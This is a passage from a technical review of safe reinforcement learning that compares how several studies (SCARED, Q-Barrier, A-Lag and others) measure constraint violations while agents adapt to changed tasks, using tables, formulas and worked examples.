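Combining the two mechanisms gives the lowest early rate, but the shield alone is better on the other two metrics. The early advantage is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 3.4% to 5.4% for the combination and 3.9% to 6.3% for the shield alone.

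Tomashevskiy notes that the metrics don't measure recovery from an isolated change, because further switches may fall within a window. Traffic conditions change with a probability of 0.5 at every step, so an early window of 1,000 steps contains about 500 switches. Nearly every step of the run therefore belongs to both an early window and a late one, and the late windows differ mainly in leaving out the first 3,000 steps of training. Even in the mildest setting, where conditions stay the same with a probability of 0.99, an early window contains about ten switches.

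Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The early rate is an average over windows of 1,000 steps, so it can't exceed the rate in the worst 1,000 consecutive steps. But for the shield alone, the early rate is 5.10% and the worst-window rate is 3.35%. The version with only the penalty has the same problem. Either the metrics come from different runs or the calculation differs from the published definitions, so the rankings need checking before anyone relies on them.

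Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the study lacks a complete analysis of task performance. Without reported returns, readers can't rule out that the safer versions drove too cautiously to merge.

A related study of the same driving task does report reward. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, compared an unconstrained agent, fixed constraints, and constraints that adapt to current and predicted traffic:

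| | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Adaptive constraints led to about two-thirds fewer violations than fixed ones, but 8% less reward. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a violation is. A fixed constraint tight enough to lower the reward to the same level (109.70) might also have reduced violations, so a fairer test would include several fixed constraints. The adaptive method also reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them and might violate constraints while doing so.

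### An earlier study of adaptation

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) already reported safety both during and after adaptation in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*. They plotted the share of unsafe steps in each episode while their agents adapted, then tested the agents across the whole range of conditions. In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a cart, with new lengths and masses in every episode. In the other, a robot arm had to deliver medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, who moved differently each time.

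CASRL infers the current conditions from recent experience and plans with a learned model. It also checks each plan against an older model, trained before the conditions began to vary. The older model is less accurate, but the extra check clearly reduced violations early in adaptation and lowered the return only slightly.

The plots for the feeding robot show another case where an agent seemed safe only because it could not yet violate the constraints. The violation rate was low at first and then jumped, because the robot had to learn to control its arm before it could reach the patient. An experimenter who stopped before the jump would have wrongly concluded that the robot was safe.

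The baseline PCPO needed far more data than the other methods, so Chen and colleagues plotted only its best average performance after convergence. The results therefore show the other methods' violations during adaptation but not PCPO's. PCPO could have violated the constraints many more times during its long training than the plotted level suggests.

### What a frozen policy would have done

A total cost after a shift combines the harm that the shift causes with the effect of adapting to it. To separate them, an experimenter can freeze a copy of the policy just before the shift and run it under the new conditions without any updates. If both policies run for *n* episodes, the cost that adaptation prevented is

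$$\Delta S_n = S_n^{\text{frozen}} - S_n^{\text{adapting}}.$$

Agent A takes 550 unsafe steps over its 20 episodes, but this count alone doesn't show whether adaptation prevented unsafe steps or added them. That depends on how many the old policy would have taken if it had been left frozen. At 200 per episode, the frozen policy would have taken 4,000 unsafe steps, so adaptation prevented 3,450. At 15 per episode, it would have taken 300, so adaptation added 250.

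A frozen policy can also violate few constraints because it no longer works, so its return matters too. Adaptation that adds 250 unsafe steps may be worthwhile if the robot could not otherwise do its job, but not if the frozen policy's return was still close to the adapted policy's.

This baseline is easy to run in a simulator but can be dangerous on hardware, where 4,000 unsafe steps would be hard to justify just for a comparison. SLowRL offers a partial solution because its correction starts at zero, so the robot follows the old policy, apart from exploration noise, until the first update. Counting failures in that period separately would give a rough estimate of the frozen policy's failure rate without any extra risk.

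Daneshmand and colleagues include the frozen policy in their comparison of returns but don't report how many times it failed. They describe it as deliberately fragile, so it may have fallen often. If it fell more than 14 times in the same amount of trotting, even full fine-tuning without safety mechanisms would have reduced falls.

Coursey and colleagues could add the missing baseline with little extra work. Methods with elastic weight consolidation already save the policy's parameters at the end of each period. Running the saved policy for a few episodes in the next condition would show how much harm the damage causes on its own. A second baseline could reload the policy saved the last time the robot was in the same condition. This would require recognizing the condition, but a missing leg is easy to detect, and the timing of each change is already available to the agents. In five of the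 eight periods, this baseline would start with a policy trained for the robot's current body, so a continual-learning method ought to do at least as well.

| Study | Violations during adaptation | Violations after adaptation | Return | Frozen policy as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursey and colleagues | Total cost per visit | In plots only | Last 20 episodes of each task, or success rate | No |
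| Daneshmand and colleagues | Number of failures | Not reported | Mostly in plots | For return only |
| Tomashevskiy, adjustment speed | Early, late and worst violation rates | Not reported separately | Not reported | No |
| Tomashevskiy, adaptive constraints | Number of violations during evaluation | Not reported separately | Mean reward | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of unsafe steps, in plots | Share of unsafe steps, in plots | In plots | No |

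## Agents that adapt within a few episodes

Coursey and colleagues' robots spend 1,000 episodes in each condition, so three disastrous episodes at the start barely show in a plot of the whole run. In-context agents get only 10 to 50 episodes on each new task in the experiments below. Researchers number these episodes from the agent's first contact with the task and plot the return and cost of each one. Unless a study leaves initial exploration episodes out of the count, the accounting window starts at the shift, and readers can see how dangerous the agent was before it knew anything about its task.

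Three recent methods, SCARED, Q-Barrier and A-Lag, apply in-context adaptation to the CMDP. Moeini, Kwon, Zhang and Feng co-wrote all three papers, so the evidence comes from a single research group, which also designed the benchmarks. These benchmarks move the goals and hazards or change a speed limit, but they keep the robot's dynamics the same, so the results are only indirect evidence about a robot that has lost a motor.

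### A constraint on every episode

If G_k and C_k are the return and cost of the *k*-th episode on a new task, *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* sets the agent this problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d \;\text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Return adds up over the *K* episodes, but each episode has its own cost constraint. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker constraint, under which cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones:

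$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d.$$

If the costs in the table for the three example agents are expected costs, A averages 27.5 per episode over 20 episodes, B averages 26 and C averages 25. C meets the weaker constraint, which has a limit of 25, and A and B narrowly miss it. None of them meets the every-episode constraint, which A breaks in three episodes, C in ten and B in all 20.

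Even the stricter version limits only an expectation. The earlier policy that has 70 unsafe steps in about one episode in ten satisfies it, but has an 88% chance of at least one such episode over 20 independent episodes.

Testing the constraint directly would mean repeating the whole adaptation many times on the same task with the same limit, then averaging the cost of each episode across the repeats. The published experiments don't do this. In the A-Lag study, for example, Kwon and colleagues ran each trained network 15 times on every test task but drew a new limit for each run. Each network has only one run per combination of task and limit, which is too few to estimate an expected cost. The plotted curves are averages over many tasks and limits.

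### SCARED and Safe AD

SCARED trains a network on many simulated tasks under the every-episode constraint. A standard Lagrangian method would need a separate penalty for each episode. The designer would then have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and the penalties for later episodes could get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. SCARED has one penalty, λ, for all episodes and maximizes

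$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k] - d\big).$$

The second sum is the positive-part violation. If agent C's costs were expected costs, its penalty would be 250λ, whereas a single penalty on its net violation would be zero. After each policy update, λ changes in proportion to how far the highest expected episode cost is above or below the limit.

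*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* proves that if this procedure converges, the resulting policy meets the constraint and earns the highest return possible under it. The paper doesn't prove that the procedure converges. Because training uses only the training tasks, the result also doesn't guarantee anything about a new task with hazards in different places.

The benchmarks make the hazards hard to find. SafeDarkRoom is a nine-by-nine grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent knows only its own position and gets 50 episodes of up to 30 steps. Each step onto an obstacle has a cost of 1. SafetyPoint and SafetyCar are continuous versions of this task, in which a robot navigates without sensors that detect hazards. In the other two environments, the simulated HalfCheetah and Ant run under speed limits that were absent from training.

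In training, goals and obstacles cluster near the centre of the map, where the agent starts. In testing, they cluster near the edge, so an agent that repeated its training routes would look in the wrong places. The chance of an obstacle at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to e^(−r/2) in training and to e^(r/2) in testing. A corner of the grid is about 5.7 cells from the centre, so an obstacle is about 1/17 as likely there as at the centre in training, and about 17 times as likely in testing.

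Some cost is hard to avoid in these tasks, because the agent discovers an obstacle by stepping on it. A cost limit above zero allows for this, and a good agent incurs that cost early and then remembers what it learned.

The main baseline, Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), trains a network to predict the next action in records of a standard algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, learning each training task. On a new task, the network should improve from episode to episode as the recorded algorithm did. But the records also contain the algorithm's early mistakes, and for the continuous tasks they include high-cost exploration by design, so a network that imitates them faithfully would presumably also be unsafe at first.

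SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. Safe AD also improved in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly. On the Ant, Safe AD's cost rose and its return fell. In the navigation tasks, its return improved but its cost did not fall. These results appear only as plotted curves, so readers can't compare the first few episodes precisely.

A falling cost curve also doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its limit, because each curve pools runs with different limits. In SafeDarkRoom, the limits are spread evenly from 1 to 10. An agent with a cost of 5 in every episode would be below the average limit of 5.5 but would exceed its own limit in 44% of runs.

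A second set of plots avoids this problem by showing the worst-episode cost at each limit. SCARED's worst-episode cost tracked the limit closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. This is the strongest evidence that SCARED responds to the limit, although these plots still average over tasks. With a limit of 10, nine tasks with a worst-episode cost of 5 and one with a cost of 40 would average 8.5, which is under the limit even though one task far exceeded it.

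### Q-Barrier and the first episodes

SCARED's network receives the remaining cost allowance as an input, but nothing forces it to choose an action that fits. Q-Barrier adds a shield, a layer that can change which action the robot takes. In the continuous tasks, SCARED proposes eight candidate actions at each step. Four learned predictors estimate how much cost the rest of the episode would bring after each action, and the shield uses the highest of the four estimates, Q̂(a). If *B* is what remains of the limit, the weight of action *a* is

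$$w(a) = e^{-\max(0,\; \hat{Q}(a) - \alpha B)},$$

and the robot picks a candidate at random in proportion to these weights. The factor α is 1.5 in the navigation tasks and 1.25 elsewhere, so the shield ignores a moderate predicted overspend. Suppose the robot has 4 left in a navigation task. The threshold is then 6, and the robot picks an action with a predicted cost of 8 about a seventh as often as one with a predicted cost of 6 or less. (This leaves out a rescaling of the costs.)

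Kwon and colleagues compared Q-Barrier with SCARED on 100 test tasks per environment. Their main results are averages over the episodes of each run, except in the navigation tasks, where they start only after Q-Barrier has become the cheaper method. They also report the reduction in average episode cost across a range of limits, and that calculation includes every episode:

| | Mean cost, SCARED | Mean cost, Q-Barrier | Reduction | Reduction across limits, all episodes |
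|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1.66 | 0.87 | 47.2% | 44.1% |
| SafetyAnt | 1.34 | 0.34 | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| SafetyPoint, from episode 3 | 4.00 | 2.99 | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| SafetyCar, from episode 2 | 2.95 | 2.37 | 19.7% | 1.0% |

In the first three rows, the two calculations give nearly the same result. On SafetyPoint and SafetyCar, Q-Barrier has about a fifth to a quarter fewer violations than SCARED if counting starts after the first one or two episodes, but almost the same number if those episodes are included.

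These figures give a rough estimate of the early cost. If the runs last 20 episodes, as in the SCARED experiments, Q-Barrier incurs about 18 fewer units of cost than SCARED on SafetyPoint from episode 3 onward but only about 2 fewer over the whole run, so it must have incurred about 16 more in the first two episodes. On SafetyCar, it must have incurred about 10 more in the first episode alone. The limits in these tasks range from 10 to 50 per episode, so an extra 10 equals the strictest limit but is only a fifth of the loosest.

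If Q-Barrier continued to incur less cost than SCARED by the same amount each episode, its total cost would drop below SCARED's at about episode 18 on SafetyPoint and episode 19 on SafetyCar. If the task changed every ten episodes, SCARED would have the lower total cost in both environments.

Q-Barrier violated more constraints than SCARED in the early episodes, but its return was also higher. On SafetyCar, its return passed 0.9 by episode 5, compared with about episode 7 for SCARED. SCARED may have looked safer at first partly because it was reaching fewer goals. The shield works from the first step, but its predictors can't locate the hazards with an empty history, and the factor of 1.5 leaves the robot room to explore.

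Q-Barrier reduced cost by 81% on the HalfCheetah, but the robot also ran less. Its mean return was 154, compared with 253 for SCARED, so the reduction doesn't show that Q-Barrier would be safer at the same return. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was too cautious because its learned model of the environment was least accurate on this robot. A stricter shield, which rejects every candidate predicted to exceed the cost limit if any other is available, raised both return and cost on the HalfCheetah. On the Ant, Q-Barrier improved return from 248 to 324 while cutting cost by three-quarters, so inactivity can't explain the lower cost.

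The theory behind the shield bounds how far an episode can exceed its limit, provided the predictors start with an action predicted to stay within that limit. The bound adds up three errors at every step: the error in the predicted cost, the error in the predicted next state, and the error from choosing an action other than the lowest-cost one. Over 75 steps, a combined error averaging 0.1 per step would allow an excess of 7.5. Kwon and colleagues don't claim that the shield guarantees safety.

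### A-Lag and the size of violations

Kwon and colleagues returned to Safe AD in the A-Lag study and first changed what the network imitates. The new teacher searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, exploring more when it has more of its cost allowance left, then hands over to an expert. In the running tasks, it raises its speed every 25 steps while the allowance permits, until it incurs its first cost, so it finds the speed limit by exceeding it. With the stronger expert, the teacher exceeded the cost limit in 5% to 13% of its episodes, depending on the environment. With the weaker expert, which supplied half of the histories, it did so in 5% to 33%.

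A-Lag then adds a correction to the trained network while the robot is working. A small extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action, and the robot's policy becomes

$$\pi_{\lambda}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat{c}(a)}.$$

The multiplier λ starts at zero and changes only between episodes:

$$\lambda_1 = 0, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \min\Big(\lambda_{\max},\; \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{C_k - d}{d_{\max}}\Big)\Big),$$

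where d_max is the highest limit used in that environment. In DarkRoom, the grid task, η and λ_max are both 1 and d_max is 15. If the limit is 5 and the first episode costs 11, λ rises to 0.4. If the second episode costs 2, λ falls to 0.2.

The correction therefore gives no protection in the first episode of any new task, when the robot has the least information about the task. The underlying policy still receives the remaining allowance as an input, but it responds only as it learned to in training. The running tasks last ten episodes, so a tenth of each run is uncorrected. The correction can also build up slowly. On the DarkRoom training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at about the tenth episode.

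This study goes further than the other two in reporting how often each method exceeded its limit and by how much. In the table, Safe AD comes first in each cell and A-Lag second. "Mean excess" is the positive-part violation per episode, and dividing it by the share of episodes over the limit gives the average size of a violation:

| | Mean episode cost | Episodes over the limit | Mean excess | Average size of a violation | Final return |
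|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.39 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 0.894 / 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 3.88 | 30 / 28 | 0.173 / 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 3.99 | 28 / 24 | 0.489 / 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 1.99 | 20 / 13 | 206.7 / 218.5 |
| Ant | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 2.23 | 6 / 12 | 350.9 / 286.4 |

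A-Lag has the lower mean cost in all five environments and the lower final return in four. Judging by mean cost alone would overstate the safety of both methods. In CarGoal, A-Lag's mean cost is 11.80, well below the average limit of 30 (limits range from 10 to 50), but about one episode in six exceeds its limit, by an average of 24.

On both running tasks, the method that exceeds the limit less often exceeds it by more. On the Ant, A-Lag exceeds the limit about half as often as Safe AD but by about twice as much each time, so the mean excess is nearly the same. On the HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeds the limit more often but by less. If returns were equal, an engineer whose robot can tolerate small violations would prefer A-Lag on the HalfCheetah and Safe AD on the Ant, while one who has to stop the robot after any violation would prefer the other method on each task.

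The correction didn't cause all of these differences. Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag with its multiplier held at zero, which leaves a policy trained in the same way as Safe AD. On the Ant, that policy had a mean cost of 3.54, compared with 5.55 for Safe AD, so the gap probably reflects random variation in training. Turning the correction on raised the cost to 4.08, although comparing the finished method with Safe AD would suggest that the correction lowered it. The correction reduced violations from 21.0% of episodes to 18.4% but increased the mean excess from 1.56 to 2.23. In CarGoal, it lowered the mean cost from 14.28 to 11.80.

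Returns also depend on which episodes are counted. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag's advantage of 11.8 is measured over the last three episodes. Over all ten, the two methods earned 242.6 and 242.5.

In every environment, A-Lag's violations became rarer and smaller after the first episode. Some of that improvement comes from the growing history, since Safe AD, which has no multiplier, also had a sharp drop in cost after the first episode in both running tasks. The paper shows these changes only in plots, although the first-episode violation rate would measure the effect of the late start.

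A fixed multiplier acts from the first step. Kwon and colleagues chose one for each environment using the training tasks. On the Ant, it gave a lower mean cost than the adaptive version (3.49 versus 4.08) and a lower mean excess (1.78 versus 2.23), but its return was 12 points lower. In the other four environments, the adaptive version had the lower mean cost and excess. Starting the adaptive multiplier at the fixed value might combine their advantages, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test this.

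These results come from three trained networks per method. A-Lag's cost was lower than Safe AD's for all three networks in CarGoal and on the Ant, and for two of the three elsewhere. The result also depends on the training data. In a separate experiment that varied the proportions of strong and weak teachers, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 cases. With only weak teachers, its mean cost on the Ant was 18.95, three times Safe AD's.

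Kwon and colleagues didn't compare A-Lag with SCARED or Q-Barrier, because those methods train by interacting with the tasks, whereas A-Lag learns from fixed records. The published results can't be compared either, because the task settings differ. A-Lag's DarkRoom is a 13-by-13 grid with 50 obstacles, and its running tasks allow a cost of up to 15 per episode instead of 5.

### Averages over tasks and anytime safety

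An in-context agent may meet many new tasks in its working life, so another possibility is to average violations over tasks. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2023 framework by Khattar and colleagues that bounds regret for both reward and constraints in this way, for agents that learn a good starting point from earlier tasks and then update their parameters. If V_m is the violation on task *m*, a task-averaged violation over *M* tasks has the general form

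$$\bar{V} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m.$$

This is a sensible measure of whether experience with earlier tasks makes later ones safer. If a robot has a positive-part violation of 305 on its first task, like agent A, and 20 on each of the next nine, like agent B, its average is 48.5. If later tasks also stay at 20, the average after 100 tasks is about 23. But the average can be low even if one task has a large violation. A robot with no violation on 99 tasks and 2,000 excess unsafe steps on the last would average only 20. If V_m is a net violation, cautious tasks can also cancel out dangerous ones.

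Xu and Zhu (2025) claim a stronger guarantee, which they call anytime safety, for their method SafeMeta. It covers the policies the agent uses while adapting as well as the final one. Under such a guarantee, safe tasks can't offset unsafe ones, nor can later policies offset earlier ones. For a CMDP, though, each policy's cost is still an average over the episodes it could produce.

SafeMeta updates its parameters on each new task with a one-step formula. In the SCARED experiments, it earned higher returns than the other baseline that updates its parameters, but its violations in the running tasks didn't decrease. In the Q-Barrier experiments on HalfCheetah, Kwon and colleagues measured an average cost of about 6 per episode for SafeMeta, when the limit was 1. This doesn't disprove Xu and Zhu's theorem because, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out, they assume that the agent knows the new task.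 In these benchmarks, the speed limit is hidden until the robot breaks it.
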